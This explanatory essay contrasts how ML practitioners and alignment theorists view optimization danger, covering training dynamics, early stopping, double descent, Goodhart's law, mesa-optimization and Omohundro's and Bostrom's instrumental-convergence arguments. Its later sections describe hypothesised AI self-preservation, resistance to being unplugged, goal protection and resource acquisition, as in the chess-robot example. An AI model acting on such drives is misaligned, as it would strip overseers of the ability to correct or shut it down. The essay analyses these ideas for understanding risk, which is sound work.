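# Why machine learning practitioners and alignment theorists judge the danger of optimization differently

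## The disagreement and its terms

In AI research, optimization means searching for options that score high on some measure. Nearly every modern AI system comes from such a search, and since the early 2000s researchers have disagreed about how dangerous a much more powerful search would be. They disagree partly because they picture different things when they hear the word. People who train neural networks tend to hear "optimizes a goal" and picture an error curve that drops steeply and then levels off, in a training run that whoever started it can stop. People who study the theory of advanced AI tend to picture an agent that compares every plan open to it and carries out the one that scores highest, even if nobody who wrote the score had thought of that plan.

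Practitioners are people whose main work is building, training or testing machine learning systems. Alignment theorists reason, largely from abstract models, about whether very capable AI would pursue what its makers intend. Many people do both, and some central texts belong to both camps. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) sets out one of the theorists' best-known worries, and was supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the theory of advanced AI. Yet its subject throughout is the training of neural networks, which is practitioners' work.

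The groups differ less than one might expect on some questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about ten of them safety researchers, and asked how far they agreed with various statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The groups differed widely on "We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly", which averaged 1.29 among safety researchers, 2.93 among academics and 2.71 in industry. They differed much less on whether self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, where the averages were 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36 respectively. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship, so these numbers are rough at best.

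The meaning of "alignment" varies at least as much as that of the group labels. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find researchers using it for a system that reliably does its task, for a system that does not worsen harmful trends in society, and for a system that does not steer the world somewhere bad. These goals can conflict. An engineer who gets a chatbot to invent fewer facts has improved its alignment in the first sense, but a colleague who worries about AI systems taking control may think the system has only become more competent, without becoming safer.

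### How training works

A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, known as weights or parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling dogs from cats. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, and the model has to turn those into a single answer, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. How well it does this depends on the weights. To find good ones, the practitioner needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. A common choice adds up the squared errors:

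J(θ) = ½ Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ; θ))²

Here xₖ is the k-th picture, yₖ its correct label, and f(xₖ; θ) the model's answer when its weights are θ.

Gradient descent is the standard method for lowering the loss. Hanada compares it to finding the bottom of a valley in complete darkness with the help of a ball: put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. In symbols, each weight moves by a small step against the slope,

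θᵢ → θᵢ − ε ∂J/∂θᵢ,

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If ε is small enough, each step lowers the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the squared slopes. This is where the flattening curve comes from, because as the ground levels out the slopes shrink and so does the gain from another step. Take a model with a single weight and a loss of ½(θ − 3)². Starting from θ = 0 with ε = 0.1, the loss goes from 4.5 to 3.65 to 2.95, and every step removes 19% of whatever remains. By the hundredth step there is almost nothing left to remove. (With many weights the ball may also settle in a hollow that is not the lowest point of the landscape.)

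A model with enough weights can reach a low loss by memorizing its training examples instead of learning the right thing, so practitioners keep some data out of training and measure performance on that. They usually hold out a validation set for choosing between versions of the model and a test set that they leave alone until the end. If they used the test set to make those choices, it would no longer be a good guide to performance on new data. A model overfits when it fits accidental patterns in its training examples and does worse on new ones. A common remedy is early stopping, which means ending training once performance on held-out data stops improving.

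In Hanada's example of a misleading pattern, several of the dog pictures show Siberian huskies in the snow, so the model may learn that snow means dog. Held-out data will expose that rule only if it contains some huskies on grass or some cats in the snow. If all the pictures came from the same photographer in the same winter, the test score may look excellent even if the model has learned the wrong rule.

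Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of correct labels. The model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that earned a high score, or reward, more likely. For chatbots, developers often collect human judgements of the answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers.

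### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Developers can hardly avoid using proxies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function to optimize, but people disagree about what even widely shared ideals such as truthfulness mean.

A proxy that used to track what you care about may stop tracking it once you try to optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in British monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. Sometimes the person in charge interferes with the measure directly, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anyone anything. Sometimes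 other people game it, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Selecting for a high proxy score can go wrong in at least two ways without any cheating, and the difference between them matters a good deal for the dispute over AI. In the first, the proxy is the true goal plus random noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, an option that scores ten points above average is, on average, only about five points above average on the true goal. The higher-scoring option is still the better choice on average. In the second, strong selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A simple formula may fit the known data well only because the terms it leaves out are small there. A search for extreme scores can reach cases where those terms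 dominate and a higher score can mean a worse outcome.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general problem as further optimization becoming "ineffective or harmful". A fair amount of the disagreement between practitioners and theorists comes from the difference between those two outcomes. Wasted effort is a reason to stop a run, but over-optimization, which means pushing a proxy until the thing it stands for gets worse, is a reason to worry about what happens if nobody stops the run.

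Whether optimization has a natural stopping point depends partly on the objective. A bounded objective has a limit in scope, time or attainable score beyond which nothing more is gained. Squared error, for instance, cannot fall below zero. An open-ended objective always leaves more to gain. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) includes a condition in its mathematical definition of an optimizer to exclude one strange consequence of this. Without that condition, if value has no upper limit, a process could count as an optimizer even if it made the world worthless almost every time, as long as it kept a tiny chance of an enormously good outcome. Suppose an outcome worth n² occurs with probability 1/n, and the result is otherwise worth nothing. The average value is n, which grows without limit as n rises, even though the chance of getting anything shrinks towards zero.

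A bound on the loss, though, limits only the number that the training algorithm lowers. We can't infer from it whether the finished model pursues anything or, if it does, whether that goal is bounded.

### Three things called an optimizer

The word "optimizer" causes confusion because people use it to mean the training algorithm, the trained model or an ideal agent.

Both sides agree that gradient descent is an optimizer. It searches for weights that give a low loss. But it only changes the weights, and it has no model of its surroundings or of the person who might stop the training run.

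The trained model is distinct from the algorithm that trained it, and may not be an optimizer at all. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching for a way to do so. Most image classifiers do not search in this sense either. But a neural network could learn to run its own planning procedure, and then both the training algorithm and the network would be optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (they give *mesa* as Greek for "below").

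A trained model's objective may differ from the one used to train it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of them, so the training scores can't show which objective the agent learned. In a maze with a blue door and red furniture, an agent that learned the first would go to the door, while one that learned the second would go to the furniture.

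The ideal agent is a piece of mathematics. For each available action a, it takes every possible outcome s, multiplies the value U(s) of that outcome by the probability that a leads to it, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | a) U(s)

Nobody has built such an agent for the real world, and nobody could carry out the calculation it requires. Theorists use it because it is simple enough to reason about exactly, and because they suspect that more capable systems will resemble it more closely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* describes a scenario in which researchers train an agent, check that its value function is similar enough to human values, and then deploy it to optimize the world. A practitioner is likely to object to the scenario's assumption that training leaves the agent with a value function, which it then optimizes.

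Even when the three objects are kept separate, "optimizing" is ambiguous. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes running an optimization algorithm from systematically pushing one's surroundings in some direction. A program that solves systems of linear constraints runs an optimization algorithm without pushing its surroundings in any direction. A simple reinforcement learning agent can push its surroundings in some direction by looking up each move in a table, with no internal search. Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, complained that arguments about AI risk conflate the two senses, and gave an example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which software that searches hard for a solution finds a plan to acquire more computers and remove the people who might interrupt it.

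Some readers of the post did not accept the complaint. One replied that every program runs on physical hardware and so acts on the world, whatever its designer intended. That inference seems hasty, since a computer can warm a room slightly without steering what happens in it. Another objection is harder to dismiss. A solver may have no tendency to become an agent by itself, but gradient descent changes it from outside, and could produce internal search early in training and a system that acts on its surroundings later. Whether this happens depends on training, so it can't be settled from the definitions.

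Vocabulary makes it easier to confuse what a model is trained on with what it wants. Turner, in *Danger of suggestive terminology*, warns against using "objective" both for a loss function and for whatever governs a model's choices, and against assuming that a model must want its "reward" because of the name. A reward changes the weights, but the resulting model may or may not seek it. Turner's list of loaded words includes theorists' inventions such as "mesa objective" as well as "learning", "reasoning" and "hallucination", which practitioners use every day.

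### Telling the disagreements apart

These disputes differ in what would resolve them. A dispute is factual if an observation could settle it. If it shrinks once both sides agree on which system they are discussing, it comes from reference classes, the sets of known cases that people use to predict a new one. If it remains after they agree on both the facts and the system, it concerns the burden of proof, meaning who has to show what before anyone goes ahead.

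The disagreement about the maze is factual. If two people disagree about whether the agent learned to seek doors or red things, they can repaint the doors and watch what it does. Claims about a system that does not exist yet are harder to settle, because the two sides have to decide which existing systems count as evidence about it, usually by appealing to reference classes.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) did something close to this sorting on a large scale in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, and classified where each pair diverged. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the others were resolved) concerned what causes what, 25.7% concerned forecasts, 19.0% concerned present facts and 11.1% concerned values. Podcast guests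 are not a sample of either group, and the categories do not map neatly onto the three above. Forecasts are factual claims that can be checked later. Causal claims are harder to place, and many seem to be disagreements about reference classes. Koçak and colleagues sum up the existential-risk debate as design versus emergence, that is, whether AI is an artifact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour or a process that develops beyond what they can foresee.

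The dispute can shrink when both sides name the same system, as they do in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had forecast that AI would transform the world within about a decade, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that it would spread gradually, as electricity did. In the essay, they defined "strong AGI" roughly as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. Both sides accepted that AI before that point would be a broadly normal technology, and that strong AGI would not be if it arrived within the next decade. They still disagreed, mostly about whether and how soon it would arrive. The forecasters' median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought that building it would require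 a long feedback loop with the real world. That disagreement is still large, but much of it will be resolved with time.

The burden of proof is the hardest of the three to observe in isolation. In the simplest case, two people see the same model and test results and expect the same range of outcomes, but one would delay the release until somebody shows that it is safe, while the other would go ahead unless somebody shows that it is not. Real disputes also involve other differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of debate in 2023 between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with strong track records rather than machine learning practitioners. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics'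 from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they could find that would resolve by 2030 was whether evaluators would detect dangerous abilities such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown, and learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

Different reference classes explain some of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group was also prepared to act on a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics mostly wanted a demonstration. Still, people with low estimates were not always relaxed about the risk. One participant on the sceptical side remarked that, for a sceptic, a 1% risk is a high one.

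## What training neural networks taught practitioners, 1990s to 2020

Practitioners know optimization best through training runs, and much of what they know comes from runs that didn't work. In his 2019 guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, warned that gradient descent "does not magically make your network work".

The step size alone can ruin a run. In the earlier one-weight example with the loss ½(θ − 3)², each step multiplies the distance to the answer by 1 − ε. At ε = 2.1 the factor is −1.1, so each step jumps over the answer and lands further away on the other side. After fifty steps the weight is more than a hundred times as far off as when it started. Practitioners call this divergence. The loss of a real network is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The steepest direction limits the step size, and a step small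 enough to prevent divergence can make progress along the flat directions so slow that the run seems to have stalled.

The slope is also an estimate, computed from a random batch of examples because an exact calculation would mean going through every training example before each step. This makes the loss fluctuate, so anyone watching the curve has to judge whether a rise is noise or the start of a real problem.

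Practitioners change an objective when they don't like what it produces. They add a penalty, drop a data source or add another stage of training. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes several recent cases. Long training on multi-step tasks left the smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team added a short stage that trained them on preferences between outputs, using examples of their own looping. Reinforcement learning on mathematics caused the variety of the smallest model's outputs to collapse, so the team switched to alternating mathematics with coding. People who work this way come to treat the objective as provisional, whereas the theorist's ideal agent has one value function from the start and nobody revises it.

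### Stopping early

Early stopping probably did more than any other habit to shape practitioners' sense of what too much optimization does. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the idea to applied mathematics in 1974 and to neural networks in 1989. By the late 1990s there was a standard recipe, which Prechelt spelled out in *Early Stopping*. Practitioners set aside about a third of the training data as a validation set and measured the error on it every five epochs or so, an epoch being one pass through the training data. They stopped as soon as the error was higher than at the previous check, and kept the weights from the previous check.

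Real validation curves are messier than this recipe assumes. On one small dataset about types of glass, the validation error of Prechelt's network dipped 16 times before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400, and it was lowest at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping after the first deep dip at epoch 45, and yielded a validation error only 1.1% lower. Prechelt also compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 runs on 12 problems. Rules that stopped later produced networks that were about 4% better on average, but training took about four times as long. None of the rules guaranteed that training would stop, so Prechelt also capped runs at 3,000 epochs.

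The stakes in these experiments were low. Someone who trained for too long lost some computer time and got a slightly worse glass classifier.

Stopping early helps because a short run can't move the weights very far, and in a simple case one can calculate exactly how far they get. Suppose that along one direction the loss is

L(w) = ½ λ (w − w*)²,

where w* is the value that fits the training data best and λ is the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises on either side of w*. The slope is λ(w − w*), so a gradient step of size η leaves

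wₜ₊₁ − w* = (1 − ηλ)(wₜ − w*).

Every step multiplies the remaining error by the same factor. If the weight starts at zero, then after t steps

wₜ = [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ] w*.

The bracketed term is the fraction of w* learned so far. The formula applies to any number of weights because a quadratic loss splits into independent directions, each with its own λ.

Ridge regression is an older way to hold weights back. It adds a penalty ½αw² to the loss and then minimizes the sum completely. The slope of the sum is λ(w − w*) + αw, which is zero at

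w = λ/(λ + α) · w*.

In a nearly flat direction, the stopped run learns a fraction of about ηλt, and ridge regression learns about λ/α. These fractions match when α = 1/(ηt), so a longer run corresponds to a weaker penalty. With η = 0.1 and t = 50, α is 0.2, and the two methods compare as follows.

| Curvature λ | Learned after 50 steps | Learned under the ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 83% |
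| 0.1 | 39.5% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The training examples hardly differ from each other along the flat directions, so the data determine w* poorly there. In linear regression, the variance of the noise in w* is proportional to 1/λ, which makes it a hundred times larger at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 1. A run that stops at step 50 has learned only 4.9% of w* in the flattest direction of the table. This reduces the variance from 100 units to about 0.24, but the run also misses 95% of any real signal in that direction. If it continued to step 5,000, it would learn 99% of both the signal and the noise.

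The match with ridge regression is loose in the steepest directions, where the fractions are 99.5% and 83%. Ali and colleagues show that no choice of α makes the two methods agree in every direction. But they also prove that, for linear least squares with infinitely small steps, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the corresponding penalty. If each method uses its best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22, averaged over possible true weights. The two methods can match exactly if the penalty is allowed to differ between directions. In the example, it would be about 0.005 for λ = 1 and 0.195 for λ = 0.01, so stopping early amounts to a penalty mostly on the directions about which the data give little information.

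All of this assumes a quadratic loss and weights that start at zero. The lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* caution that deep learning almost never starts from exactly zero, and in a real network the curvature changes as the weights move. The formula carries over less well than the qualitative lesson that a short training run learns the strongest patterns first and leaves the weights fairly close to where they started. Staying close to the start is reassuring when the weights are random, because such a network can't do anything, but it is less obviously reassuring when a later round of training starts from an already capable model.

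### Curves that come back down

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues showed in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that validation error can fall again after it has started to rise during training, whereas the standard account held that it would keep getting worse. They trained image classifiers of many sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 15% of the training pictures a random wrong label. Each network trained for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual. As the networks got bigger, the test error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again. The peak came where a network was just large enough to fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

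Training time had a similar effect. When 20% of the labels were wrong, a large network's test error fell, rose and fell again within a single run. A medium-sized network's test error followed the traditional U-shaped curve, so stopping early worked best. A small network kept improving throughout.

Nakkiran and colleagues connect these results using a quantity they call effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples on which a given training procedure gets close to zero training error. Larger networks and longer training runs both increase it. They conjecture that increasing it helps when it is well below or well above the number of examples in use, and can hurt when the two are about equal. Their intuition is that a network that can only just fit the data has essentially one way of doing so, and forcing it to fit wrong labels disrupts the rest of the fit. A larger network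 has many ways to fit the same data, and gradient descent tends to find one that fits the wrong labels and still works well on new images, though they could not explain why.

It is less clear whether double descent matters to someone who stops training early. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work for a general audience, describes the effect as appearing without early stopping or other regularization. The paper itself reports that many of the effects often disappear under the best possible early stopping, but that a peak survived in networks trained without any wrong labels on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

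A commenter called samsamoa, who gave OpenAI as an affiliation, put the practitioner's case to Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization". Samsamoa argued that double descent appears only if you "train forever", and that practitioners stop early in all realistic settings, so they simply see performance improve with more data and bigger models. Hubinger agreed that early stopping should remove the effect. He was interested in the evidence about why bigger models are better, namely that training them favours solutions that carry over well to new data. That bears on his worry about learned search, because a compact search procedure could be the kind of simple solution that training favours. They mostly accepted the same experiment, but Hubinger was asking what it implied about the solutions that training finds, rather than whether the effect would show up in ordinary work,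 which was the practitioner's concern.

Because of double descent, a rule that stops training when validation performance worsens may produce a poorer model than a longer run would have, as Stephenson and Lee (2021) point out in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz explain double descent as several superimposed U-shaped curves, which arise because different parts of a network learn at different speeds. The directions in the quadratic example also learn at different speeds. At η = 0.1, fifty steps are plenty for the direction with λ = 1, but the one with λ = 0.01 needs thousands, so no single stopping time suits both. Heckel and Yilmaz found that adjusting the step sizes of the different parts of a network reduces the problem and improves early stopping.

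Grokking is a more extreme case. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on division modulo 97. The network saw half of all possible equations, with each number represented by an abstract symbol, and had to fill in the rest. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the rest stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step one million. The validation loss had started rising around step 100, and Prechelt's basic recipe would have stopped training then, before the network had learned anything general about division.

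It is unclear how far grokking extends beyond toy problems. The training set had fewer than 5,000 equations, and for some harder operations the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to the size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data perfectly, but test loss is lowest at some intermediate size, so generalization comes late if the weights take a long time to get there. Grokking therefore looks more like a product of particular settings than a general law of training. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a worsening validation curve shows what further training would do.

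### How runs end now

Training runs for most large language models end when they have used up their budget, not because validation loss starts to rise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, has historically assumed limited computing power and unlimited text. If nearly every batch is new to the model, it has little opportunity to memorize, so the training loss works almost like loss on held-out text and flattens without turning upward.

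Recent reports describe this at very different scales. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models trained for exactly 1.1 million steps each, on about 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases. Its loss fell from 1.01 at step 50,000 of the second phase to 0.98 at the end, 190,000 steps later. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a much smaller Tamil language model, cost about $4,765 to pretrain, under a cap of $5,000. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. With this schedule, the length of the run doesn't have to be fixed in advance, because a short final phase can finish off any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). *BioMatrix* (2026), which covers models of biological sequences and structures, describes a run that ended after one pass through 304.4 billion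 tokens.

In *Manacá-1B*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a Brazilian Portuguese model on two graphics cards for a planned 20,000 steps. The validation loss was still falling at the end of the schedule, and they think more text would probably have lowered it further. Samsamoa's premise does not describe these runs, but the conclusion mostly holds. A model that sees its data once or twice does not get near the point of fitting every example, where double descent occurs.

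Engineers still often interrupt training runs, usually to return to an earlier checkpoint rather than to end training. The K2 team's monitoring program checked the recent training loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a saved checkpoint if the loss had stayed high for ten steps in a row and risen far enough above its usual range. On the largest model, the team went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarts from step 199,500 kept hitting a spike at almost the same place, until the team went back to step 196,000 and the run got past it. About a thousand steps later, the spikes recurred, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The team had deliberately left out any safeguard against repeated restarts, because repeated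 failures at one step are a sign that the checkpoint needs an engineer's attention.

Nobody fully understands why these spikes happen. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that restarting from a different checkpoint and training on the same batches did not reproduce them, so bad training examples can't be the whole explanation. The K2 episode is consistent with this. Practitioners can evidently control a process quite well without being able to explain it.

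The upward turn in validation loss is also coming back. Kim and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows 3%, so developers will increasingly have to repeat their data. To study the effect, they trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on the amount of training. Validation loss rose after too many passes through the data, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Their main remedy was weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and is the network counterpart of the ridge penalty. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and with this stronger weight decay the loss fell steadily as models grew.

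Later work also supports using strong weight decay against overfitting. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a study of hundreds of small models, it cut overfitting by about 70%, although repeating the data past a certain point still did harm. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong weight decay also helps language models that learn by filling in masked words.

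### What the experience supports, and what it assumes

People who have spent years training neural networks tend to see optimization as weak, visible and easy to halt. The view that it is weak is well supported, since lowering the loss takes careful tuning, the gains shrink as a run goes on, and mistakes usually produce a useless model. The view that it is easy to halt is as well supported as anything in the field. Engineers routinely stop, rewind and restart runs, and the K2 team discarded whole branches of training without meeting any resistance. But the training algorithm had no model of the engineers, so it could hardly have resisted. These interventions are evidence about the algorithm and do not show how a trained model would behave if it could act while somebody tried to switch it off.

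Visibility is the weakest of the three. Karpathy warns in his guide that training "fails silently". Broken code often produces an error message, but a misconfigured network may train anyway and perform worse. Similarly, in the K2 runs, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points during the second stage of training, and its score on school mathematics fell by about 15, but the training loss showed no spike. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. The team knew about the drop only because it was running those tests as well as watching the loss.

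The practice depends on a held-out measure that people can trust to track what they want. Prechelt wrote that the method assumes error on the validation set will be similar to error in real use. That assumption was reasonable for a fixed dataset about glass, but ensuring it holds for a language model takes more work, even when nobody is trying to game the measure. When Menezes and colleagues converted their model to a common format for testing, the conversion dropped the step that lowercases text. The model had never seen a capital letter in training, so its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was measured as 25.0% instead of 45.3%. They found the fault by comparing the converted text processing with the original. An error that raised the score by twenty points might well have gone unnoticed for longer, because people are less inclined to investigate good results.

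A measure can also be accurate at one scale and misleading at another. When the K2 team compared mixtures of training data, they projected that the one that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion. They changed the mixture as a result.

Held-out data can reveal that a model has learned a quirk of the training examples only if the validation examples lack that quirk. If both sets share a flaw, such as every husky having been photographed in the same winter, or if the score is a proxy, the validation curve may keep improving while the model gets worse at what people care about.

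## What theorists concluded from ideal optimizers, 2008 to 2018

While practitioners watched loss curves, theorists were asking how unlikely a result would be if nobody had searched for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned that question into a formula. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, needed a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the optimizer reached, divide by the total, and you have the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power expresses that chance in bits:

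bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Reaching an outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that qualify.

A training run can look quite different on this scale than on a loss curve. In the earlier one-weight example, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 brings the weight 10% closer to the answer. The range of weights that would do at least as well also shrinks by 10%, so if all weights in some wide range count equally, every step adds the same 0.15 bits. By the hundredth step the loss has practically stopped falling, but the bit count is still rising at the same rate. The later bits bring very little improvement in the loss, because the measure ranks outcomes without counting how much better one is than another.

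Yudkowsky's readers also objected that the formula leaves out effort. A random search needs 1,024 tries on average to hit a 1-in-1,024 target, and each extra bit doubles that number, yet somebody who sees the answer at once gets the same score. Yudkowsky replied that effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that is easy for one mind can be hard for another. The score also depends on the baseline. *Hamlet*, for example, is far more improbable among random strings of letters than among plays people have written. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what counts as a random try, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes the baseline explicitly in the calculation, defining it as the outcomes expected if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action.

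Yudkowsky granted that nobody could calculate exact values for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare methods against. Still, it suggests a picture of an optimizer as something that hits very small targets by whatever route works. The formula has no term for a learning rate, a budget or a person who could stop the search.

### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, asked what such a system would do while pursuing its target. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume the following year, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted". He used the example of a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 talk, and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

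Omohundro assumed a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and said he didn't care whether its makers used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He argued that it would come to resemble the ideal agent with a utility function. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up its resources without ending up better off by its own standards, and others can make money by exploiting its circular preferences. A theorem from economics holds that an agent which avoids this kind of exploitation behaves as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that a rival is currently exploiting, but a system that could rewrite itself would have reason to fix all of them in advance.

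The drives then follow almost by arithmetic. Suppose the robot values each future game at one point and expects to play 1,000 more, but there is a 1% chance that somebody unplugs it first. Preventing that is worth ten points on average, so a robot that maximizes its score would give up as many as nine games to do it. For similar reasons, the robot would benefit from acquiring more hardware and, apart from a few odd cases, protecting its utility function from changes. It needs no fear of death to act this way, but its goal must include future games. If the goal covers only the current game, the robot has nothing to protect once that game is over.

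Omohundro complained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that very smart people kept resisting an argument his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends. He recalled red-faced audience members standing up to shout at him.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, made a calmer objection. It argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it. A chess program chooses only among chess moves, so it can't choose to guard its power cable, however much computing power it has. Designers could widen the search space to include actions in the real world, but the post argues that nobody should then be surprised if, for example, a military drone that can identify and kill people is taught chess and kills its opponent.

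Both sides can accept that a program confined to the board won't defend itself and that a machine with wider options might. They differ mainly over which of the two to treat as the typical AI system. Letting a model run commands on a computer moves it some way from the first case towards the second.

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012 and included it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system need not have humane aims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent the same subgoals. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The idea predates these texts. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing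 Superintelligence*, reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked in about 1990 that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible chess.

Bostrom's claim was more qualified than many later versions. It covered a wide range of goals, not all of them, and he presented self-preservation as useful to agents whose goals concern the future. The claim also relies on an inference, which Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, puts roughly as many kinds of agents will find power useful and *hence* will pursue it. Someone can accept that power is useful for most goals and still doubt that a given system will pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to show that a rational agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance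 and towards preserving its desires. This supports part of Bostrom's thesis, but it is a much weaker claim than the prediction that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### The variables left out

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) attacked the whole line of thought in *The Myth Of AI*, published on the website Edge that November. He argued that fears of an AI takeover recreate old religious ideas and distract people from the physical devices that do the harm. He thought that if cheap assassination drones are killing people, it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them.

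Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied in a short comment called "Of Myths and Moonshine". He wrote that the concern was that machines might become very good at making decisions that score well on a badly specified objective, not that they might become conscious. In a passage theorists have quoted ever since, he claimed that a system optimizing a function that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell later illustrated the self-preservation argument in Scientific American with a robot sent to fetch coffee.

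For example, let x be a factory's output and y the clean water left in a nearby river, in units such that x + y is at most 10 and y can't go below 0. The factory is told to maximize x. If it starts at x = 5 and y = 5, each unit of water it uses allows one more unit of output, so the optimum is x = 10 and y = 0. The objective doesn't reward draining the river, but the optimum leaves no clean water because the objective gives water no value and using it allows more output.

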